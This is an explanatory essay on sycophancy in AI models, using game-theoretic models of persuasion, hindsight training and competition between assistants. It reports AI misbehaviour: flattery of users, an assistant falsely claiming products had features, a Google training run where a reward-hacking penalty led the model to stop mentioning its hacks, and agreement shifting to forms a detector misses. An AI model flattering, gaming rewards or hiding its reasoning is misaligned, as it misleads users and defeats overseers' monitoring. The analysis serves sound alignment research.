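To penalise an assistant for agreeing with a user's mistake, developers need to detect the agreement and know that the user is wrong. Knowing this is easy for benchmark questions but hard for business plans. If developers penalised all agreement, the assistant would also withhold support from users who were right.

In the café example, this mistake makes the assistant's advice less reliable. Suppose the user thinks her plan is good, so praise counts as agreement, and training again starts from the model that praises 90% of sound plans and 20% of unsound ones. Training uses β = 3 and a one-point reward for praise. If a penalty of 2 applies only to praise of unsound plans, a user who follows the trained assistant's advice is right 99% of the time. If it applies to all praise, the assistant praises only 31% of sound plans, and she is right 78% of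 the time.

Agreement can be hard to detect. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a small classifier, a language model judge or a *linear probe*, which reads a property from a model's internal activations. They warn that a neutral reply can look much like a soft endorsement, and that training may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors.

The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that, for users with false beliefs, the starting model agrees openly in 20% of replies, agrees by implication in 5% and corrects the user in 75%. Both kinds of agreement score one point more than correction, but the detector catches only open agreement. If developers set λ from the detector's output and train with β = 3, open agreement stays at exactly 20%, so the penalty appears to have worked, but implied agreement rises from 5% to 46%.

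A similar displacement occurred in a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means using shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly, also affected the reasoning the model wrote before its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

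Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts. This suggests the pressure on the written reasoning caused the fall.

The case involved shortcuts rather than flattery, and the penalty applied to the model's reasoning rather than its reply to a user. But an agreement detector that read the model's reasoning could create the same incentive. The model might keep giving the user good news but stop writing in its reasoning that she would like to hear it. Developers would then lose a useful way to find out why it was praising her plan.

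### Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

Developers can avoid having to recognise falsehood in the reply if they wait to see what happens. Suppose the assistant reports a probability x that a plan will succeed, and later earns 1 − (Y − x)², where Y is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a *quadratic scoring rule*. An assistant that believes the probability is p expects

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

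= 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is best when x = p, so the assistant does best to report its true belief.

Adding this score to an approval reward doesn't remove all exaggeration. Suppose the café user takes reported probabilities literally and goes ahead at 50%, which earns the assistant 1 in approval. If the forecasting score has weight w, raising a report from the assistant's true estimate p to 50% lowers its expected score by w(0.5 − p)². The assistant therefore exaggerates whenever p is between 0.5 − 1/√w and 0.5. With w = 25, it reports 50% for every plan that it thinks is between 30% and 50% likely to succeed. With w = 100, it does so only for plans between 40% and 50%. As w increases, the assistant stops exaggerating the least promising plans first and those closest to 50% last.

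### How often the truth has to come out

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) studies news outlets that want a reputation for accuracy. Readers tend to think an outlet is better informed when its reports match what they already believe, so outlets slant their reports towards those beliefs. Later evidence about the truth reduces this slant, even if such evidence isn't always available.

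A similar assistant illustrates the effect. Suppose users think 70% of plans are sound. Half of all assistants are excellent and always report the truth, while the rest are ordinary and have a signal that is right 80% of the time. An ordinary assistant wants users to think it is excellent.

Suppose first that ordinary assistants report their signals honestly and nobody learns how plans turn out. Excellent assistants call 70% of plans sound and ordinary ones 62%. Users are therefore 53% sure that an assistant is excellent if it calls a plan sound, and 44% sure if it calls the plan unsound, so an ordinary assistant with an unfavourable signal would gain by hiding it.

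If users do learn the outcome, a wrong report proves that the assistant is ordinary, while a right one leaves them 56% sure that it is excellent. After an unfavourable signal, the plan is unsound with probability 0.63, so an honest report gives the assistant an average reputation of 0.35, compared with 0.20 for a favourable one. Averaged over the cases where users do and don't learn the outcome, honesty is better for the assistant's reputation if they learn it at least 38% of the time.

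### Training on hindsight

Ordinary ratings depend on what the evaluator expects to happen, and the assistant can influence that expectation by making its advice sound promising. Evaluators could wait for real outcomes, but this would make training slow, and letting people act on bad advice to generate data would be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates the user's decision and its consequences, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing them.

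In the main experiment, a simulated customer in an online shop could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant saw a table listing each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's true utility was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if her purchase didn't meet her requirement. If it did, her utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

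For each advice task, the study collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and set aside 1,200 test examples. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B acted as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes in the main results.

Throughout training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In the shop with Llama-2-7B, true utility ended below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the products had it, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

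When evaluators saw part of the outcome, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. Liang and colleagues found the same contrast in restaurant recommendations and course advice. Among assistants trained only on shopping conversations, those trained on hindsight ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on immediate ratings did worse than the original model.

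This is good evidence that the timing of ratings matters, since the method leaves the rest of the training procedure largely unchanged. The simulated customers were language models, but hindsight training also improved human participants' satisfaction and objective results in an online study. The shop is an easy case, though, because its table shows whether a product meets a requirement, and a simulator has no such table for a new café.

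Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulator gives the assistant no reason to distort its advice, because nothing the assistant tells the user can change the simulated facts. But a simulator can be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose it shows 80% of unsound café plans succeeding, and evaluators give 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for a plan the user drops. Recommending an unsound plan then earns 0.6 on average, so training would produce an assistant that recommends every plan.

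### Outcomes that nobody sees

Rewarding real outcomes is also difficult because the user's decision determines what anyone can observe. If she opens the café, she learns whether it succeeds, but if the assistant talks her out of it, nobody learns whether the advice was right, and the developer has to decide what score to give.

Suppose the developer uses the quadratic score for plans that go ahead and a fixed score for plans that don't, and the assistant gets no other reward. The user again takes the reported probability literally and goes ahead if it is at least 50%.

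| Score when she drops the plan | What the assistant gains by |
|---|---|
| 0 | Encouraging bad plans: for a plan with a 30% chance, reporting 50% earns 0.75 and honesty earns 0 |
| 1 | Discouraging good plans: for a plan with a 60% chance, reporting 49% earns 1 and honesty earns 0.76 |
| 0.75 | Neither |

A score of 0.75 works because a forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whether the plan succeeds or fails. The assistant can't gain by raising its forecast for a weak plan to the threshold, and it earns more than 0.75 on average by being honest about a strong one. But every report below 50% also earns 0.75, so the assistant has no reason to distinguish a plan with a 10% chance from one with a 45% chance. The right fixed score also depends on the user's threshold, which the developer may not know.

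Developers could instead arrange to see some outcomes regardless of what the assistant advises. They could pay for small trials of a random sample of rejected plans, such as running a market stall to test a plan for a café, and give those results extra weight. Old business records are cheaper, but they mostly cover businesses that opened, which may have been better than those that never opened.

### Rules for rewarding evidence

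A rater can also influence what an assistant reveals by deciding in advance which evidence she will reward. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a speaker's request. The speaker knows both facts and always wants her to accept. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule that makes her least likely to decide wrongly.

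Suppose a café plan's concept and finances are each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 1, independently of each other, and that the user should go ahead if the two add up to at least 1. If she checks neither, she is wrong half the time. If she always checks the finances and requires at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. She does better to let the assistant choose which part to show and to demand a higher standard. If she requires t, the probability of a mistake is

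(1 − t)² + (2t − 1)²/2

for t between 1/2 and 1. The first term covers bad plans with one impressive part, and the second covers good plans with no part that reaches the standard. The total is smallest at t = 2/3, where she is wrong one time in six.

She doesn't need to commit to this rule. If the assistant always shows the better part and its quality is v, the plan is good enough with probability (2v − 1)/v, which is at least one half exactly when v is at least 2/3. A user who judged each plan after seeing the evidence would therefore make the same decisions.

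Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) show in *Evidence Games* that this holds much more widely. Their sender holds pieces of evidence and wants the highest possible reward whatever the evidence shows. Under natural conditions, the receiver gets the same outcome by choosing the reward after seeing the disclosed evidence as by committing to a rule beforehand. These conditions include that the sender can disclose everything and does so when it has nothing to gain by hiding any of it.

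The investment game shows why. Suppose the assistant can prove the right share θ with probability q, and the user commits to investing y if it offers no proof. It then hides every share below y. Her average loss is

(1 − q) · E[(θ − y)²] + q · ∫₀^y (θ − y)² dθ

which is smallest when

(1 − q)(y − ½) + q · y²/2 = 0

The same condition determined the assistant's cut-off when the user made no commitment. With q = 0.8, the result is 31% in both cases. If y rises slightly, the assistant hides a few more shares, but these are so close to y that the user loses almost nothing.

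Commitment by the user can be valuable when the assistant can't prove anything. In the investment game with a bias of 0.04, suppose the user promises to invest whatever figure the assistant names. It names θ + 0.04, and her average loss is 0.0016, compared with 0.013 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The promise matters because she would prefer to subtract 0.04 once she heard the figure. Kartik cites Dessein's (2002) finding that handing over the decision in this way beats cheap talk unless the conflict of interest is large. He adds that costly lying can make communication the better choice at any level of conflict. In the original café example, the conflict is as large as possible, and an assistant she had promised to obey would always say "go ahead".

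Hart, Kremer and Perry's result suggests that a written rubric for rewarding evidence adds nothing if raters already draw the right conclusions from what a reply leaves out, but many receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment failed to do this. A rubric with a penalty for omitting the break clause could correct this error, as long as whoever wrote the rubric knew that the lease had one.

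## Several assistants competing for one user

A user who doubts her assistant's advice can ask another assistant. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the two assistants are rewarded for different responses from her.

### Opposed interests and checkable facts

Suppose one assistant earns approval when the café user goes ahead with her plan, another earns it when she drops the plan, and both can withhold facts but not misstate them. The first will prove the plan is sound if it is, and the second will prove it unsound if it isn't, so she always judges it correctly. She was right 85% of the time when she consulted a single assistant that could have been either kind.

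The user doesn't need to be suspicious of silence. In the investment game, a credulous user invests 50% if nobody proves anything. An assistant that wants her to invest more will prove any share above 50%, and one that wants her to invest less will prove any share below it.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition between the parties. An unsophisticated one generally can't rely on competition alone, but she can manage with less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the result as saying that all information is revealed if in each state some sender wants that state to be known.

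Opposition still helps when evidence is scarce. In the earlier case, 60% of plans are sound and an assistant finds proof only 20% of the time. With one encouraging assistant, the user is right 60% of the time. Adding a second encouraging assistant that searches independently raises this to 62%, while adding a cautious one instead raises it to 68%. *Debate*, a proposal in which two AI models argue and a human picks the winner, is the zero-sum case of the same idea.

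### Two advisers whose claims can't be checked

Cheap talk is harder to fix with a second opinion. If two assistants both want the user to invest too much, she could act on the lower of their figures. Neither would gain by exaggerating alone, because she would act on the other's honest figure. But in a 1999 draft, Battaglini points out that both could exaggerate without either losing by it. The honest equilibrium also fails if the assistants occasionally make mistakes.

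*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that full revelation is usually possible when the decision has more than one dimension, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose the user must decide how much to invest and how much to borrow. Assistant A wants both amounts to be $10,000 higher than is best for her. Assistant B wants her to invest $10,000 more and borrow $10,000 less than is best for her.

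She should ask A for the difference between the two right amounts and B for their sum. If the right amounts are $40,000 and $20,000, A reports $20,000, B reports $60,000, and she can work out both. As long as B is honest about the sum, A can raise one amount only by lowering the other equally. A wants both raised, so this would take it further from its goal. Similarly, B has no reason to lie about the sum.

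The method fails if both assistants' biases lie along the same line, for example if both want her to invest and borrow more in equal measure. Neither would then report the sum honestly. In theory, even a tiny difference in direction is enough for the method to work if each assistant knows the answer exactly. But if the directions differ by five degrees and the answers contain small independent errors, the resulting errors in the two calculated amounts are about 11 times as large as they would be with perpendicular biases.

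### When a rival adds information

Gentzkow and Kamenica study senders that choose in advance what information to produce, as in Bayesian persuasion. They begin with a case in which competition reduces information. Two firms each sell a drug that works for any given consumer with probability 0.2. Half of consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if they think it is more than 50% likely to work. Each firm can reveal whether its own drug works for each consumer, or reveal nothing. The table shows the shares of consumers who buy from firm 1 and firm 2.

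| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Firm 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Both drug firms would sell more if both revealed how well their drugs work, but each does better by staying quiet whatever the other does. AI companies may face a similar choice over whether to publish how often their assistants flatter users. The outcome changes if each firm can also reveal how well its rival's drug works, because each would then gain by doing so. AI companies that tested each other's assistants would be in that position.

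If each sender can, on its own, add any information the senders could produce together, competition never leaves receivers with less information than collusion would. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that this condition is also necessary for the result to hold for all preferences. They assume that no sender can drown out another with useless messages, which is less plausible for assistants that write several pages at a time.

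When all senders also have access to the same information, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when no sender would prefer a more informative one. Two café assistants that both maximise approval can therefore follow the policy a single one would choose, in which both praise every sound plan and the same 3/7 of unsound ones. The user is still right only 70% of the time. If one assistant instead aimed to make her drop the plan, only full revelation would be an equilibrium.

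This works only if the two like-minded assistants praise the same unsound plans. If each picked its 3/7 independently, praise from both would leave the user 70% sure that a plan was sound, and she would be right 87% of the time. But if the assistants adapted to each other, each could praise about 65% of unsound plans, and praise from both would again leave her 50% sure.

### A weighted average of misaligned assistants

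The assistants Collina and colleagues consider need not be direct opponents. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of assistant i. Their condition, *approximate market alignment*, requires weights wᵢ that are never negative and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. In words, some weighted average of the assistants' payoffs must match the user's to within ε, even if no single assistant's payoff comes close.

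Their leading example is a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose half of patients need drug A and half need drug B. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug. Each assistant gets the same 1, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | A's assistant | B's assistant | Average of the assistants |
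|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average is always the doctor's payoff plus 1, so the condition holds with ε = 0. Each assistant's payoff gives its sponsor's interests twice the weight of the patient's, but the sponsors' interests cancel out in the average.

If the doctor learned nothing and always prescribed A, A's assistant would average 2.5 and B's 0.5. If the doctor learned the truth, each would average 2, so B's assistant would reveal it. The general proof uses the same comparison. In equilibrium, no assistant gains by switching to the policy that is best for the user. Averaging those inequalities with the weights wᵢ turns the assistants' payoffs into the user's, so she can't gain much from the switch either.

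The cancellation depends on which drug makers have assistants. If some patients needed a drug C whose maker had no assistant, the average payoff would be the same, 1, for correctly prescribing C and for wrongly prescribing A.

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of the result, which make different assumptions about the user.

| What the user does | What else has to hold | What she gets in every equilibrium |
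|---|---|---|
| Knows every assistant's policy, consults them all and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to the best action | Within 2ε of what that assistant would give her |
| States her current beliefs honestly in each round, and chooses better actions more often but not always | Her information and the assistants' are substitutes, so having one makes the other less valuable | Close to the best possible, less 2ε and further losses from imprecise estimates and choices |
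| Evaluates each assistant, then uses only the one that helps her most | Nothing more | Within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her |

These results are much stronger than the limit Yachbes and Tardos found for one misaligned sender. But the second result is weaker in practice than it looks. With two actions, its formula for conversation length requires about 60 trillion rounds to guarantee payoff estimates within 0.1 nine times out of ten. Real conversations might converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

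Consulting several assistants doesn't necessarily help a user if each behaves as though it were the only one. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a prosecutor and a defence lawyer try to persuade a judge, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted. The judge, who gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, averages 5/3, the same as with no lawyers. Assistants trained separately by different companies, each on its own users' ratings, may be closer to these lawyers than to the equilibrium.

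### Does such an average exist?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, they simulated the user with a language model told to score 1,000 scenarios as an ordinary person would. The 100 "assistants" were the same model with reworded instructions. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average human rating, and the assistants were again 100 variants of one prompt.

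The best combination with non-negative weights had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single assistant's on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single assistant. On OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys, the best combination of nine language models consistently came closer to individual people's answers than the best single model did.

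In equilibria computed for small games with up to six assistants, where the user picks one, her payoff never fell below the theoretical limit. In most cases, a second assistant helped her considerably.

The dataset results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the theorems depend on the largest error for any action and state. An assistant could agree with a user on most questions and still differ greatly from her on whether she should open a café. The ETHICS test also makes the condition easier to meet, because it creates assistants by rewording the user's own instructions, so their judgements probably scatter around hers.

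### A tilt that every assistant shares

Approval training could push every assistant in the same direction. Suppose G is 1 if the café user goes ahead and 0 if she doesn't. Two companies' assistants also earn commissions from rival lenders, so let D be 1 if she borrows from the first lender, −1 if she borrows from the second and 0 if she drops the plan. Their payoffs are

U₁ = u + tG + sD

U₂ = u + tG − sD

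where t is the reward for encouragement and s the commission. With weights that add up to 1, the average is

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ = u + tG + (w₁ − w₂)sD

Equal weights remove the commission, but tG remains whatever the weights. If t is above 1, meaning that encouragement counts for more than accuracy, the theorems give the user no guarantee, and adding more assistants with the same tilt would not change this.

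Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition may hold with many assistants because developers aim at the user's interests and miss in random directions. Even if the errors are random, their formula requires 254 assistants to be 95% sure of ε = 0.1 with two actions and two states. If the errors share a bias, adding assistants only brings the average closer to u + tG.

One differently trained assistant could restore the condition. An honest assistant satisfies it alone, with a weight of 1. A cautious assistant with payoff u − tG satisfies it together with the other two, if it gets half the weight and they share the rest.

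Current assistants don't seem to offer that variety. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and every one agreed with and flattered users on average. The tilt follows the user's stated opinion, so if she tells several assistants the same thing, they all lean the same way.

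A shared tilt removes the guarantee, but she may still get accurate advice. Suppose she can tell which assistant leads her to better decisions and uses only that one. The rejected assistant could copy its rival's advice, make it slightly more accurate, and recommend its own lender. It would then win her as a user and earn the commission. Its rival could respond in the same way, and this could continue until the advice was fully accurate. So competition can overcome a shared tilt if companies gain from winning users and users choose the most accurate assistant.

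### Competing for users who like to be confirmed

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant their stories. On topics where readers share a belief, competition lowers prices, but every newspaper slants towards that belief. Where readers disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards extreme positions. Someone who read all the newspapers could still get an unbiased picture, so diversity among readers matters more for accuracy than competition.

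This is worse with assistants than with newspapers, because an assistant can slant its replies differently for each user. A newspaper prints one edition for many people, and someone who wants the other side can buy a different newspaper. A user whose assistant tailors its slant to her then gains nothing from other users' opposing views, because she never sees the replies those users get.

Competition should push assistants towards whatever amount of agreement users reward, and the evidence on that amount is mixed. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred replies that affirmed them, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy.

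*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) suggests that companies that tune models to win audiences could also make them more deceptive. In its simulations, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated, so real customers might be harder to fool, or might punish deception once they noticed it.

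Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant increase in sycophancy among models released since 2024. Their participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, rating it 0.18 points more useful on a five-point scale and choosing it again 5.6 percentage points more often. This suggests companies can win users by being more useful. The study doesn't isolate the effect of competition, since all eight companies already had rivals.

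A user can create some opposition between assistants herself by telling one that she likes the plan and another that she doubts it. Take the earlier example with five checkable facts, where an assistant has room to show two and picks those that suit the user's opinion. With one assistant that is told she likes the plan, she is right 81% of the time. A second that is told the same and shows the same two facts adds nothing. If the second is told she doubts the plan, it shows her unfavourable facts instead, and she is right 92% of the time. This works only because she can check the facts. If both assistants could write anything, each would repeat the opinion she had given it.
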